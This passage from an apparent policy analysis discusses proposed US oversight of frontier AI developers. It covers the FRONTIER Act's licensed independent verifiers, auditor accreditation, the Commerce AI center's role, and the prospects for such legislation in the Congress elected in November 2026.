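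Congress could also separate measurement from enforcement, as the FRONTIER Act would. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. The organization would have access to the company's records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. Only the Commerce Secretary could order a halt, and only the Attorney General or participating state attorneys general could sue for penalties.

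A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, so developers would know that their worst results could lead to a halt. Removing this reporting duty might make developers more open, but it would again allow findings that nobody has to act on. The bill sensibly limits automatic referral to the most serious cases.

The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a new federal body accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Auditors would then have less reason to please a company in order to be rehired. Fees from AI companies that opted in would fund the system, but this funding may be unreliable because companies could decline to take part.

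The Commerce AI center could fit into a divided system without gaining power to punish. It could keep testing models for dangers that can't be assessed without classified knowledge, which most private auditors lack. It could also write the testing methods that the Secretary would have to apply before issuing a final order. The FRONTIER Act does not assign the center either job, but the bill's sponsors could add both without changing the rest of it.

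### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When they take control in January, all bills introduced in the current Congress will have expired, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats would need Republican votes to pass most of them into law. Ending a filibuster would take four Republican senators, and overriding a Trump veto would take 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted.

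Trump's position is partly known. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House, in its March 2026 legislative framework, opposed any new federal body to regulate AI broadly and asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. The White House might accept a new Under Secretary in an existing department more easily than a new agency. But Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which would give the White House less of what it wants. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by early December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

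Oversight hearings don't need the president's signature, so they will probably come before any new law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will ask how changes of name, leadership and staff have affected the capacity and independence of the Commerce Department's AI center. It also predicts questions about the cuts at CISA and the unfinished information-sharing center for AI threats. Congress could use subpoenas to find out who told the Commerce center to stop publishing.

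Some House members have also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three leaders. If an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, members plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out the cause and advise Congress. The caucus could help Congress understand an emergency, but it would have no formal power to demand information or direct an agency.

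The way Congress divides work among its committees may be a bigger obstacle to a joint role for the two agencies. The FRONTIER Act went to the committees responsible for commerce and science, while the Homeland Security Committee handles bills on CISA. This helps explain why proposals to strengthen one agency rarely mention the other. A select committee on AI could write a single bill covering both. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out such a committee. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions.
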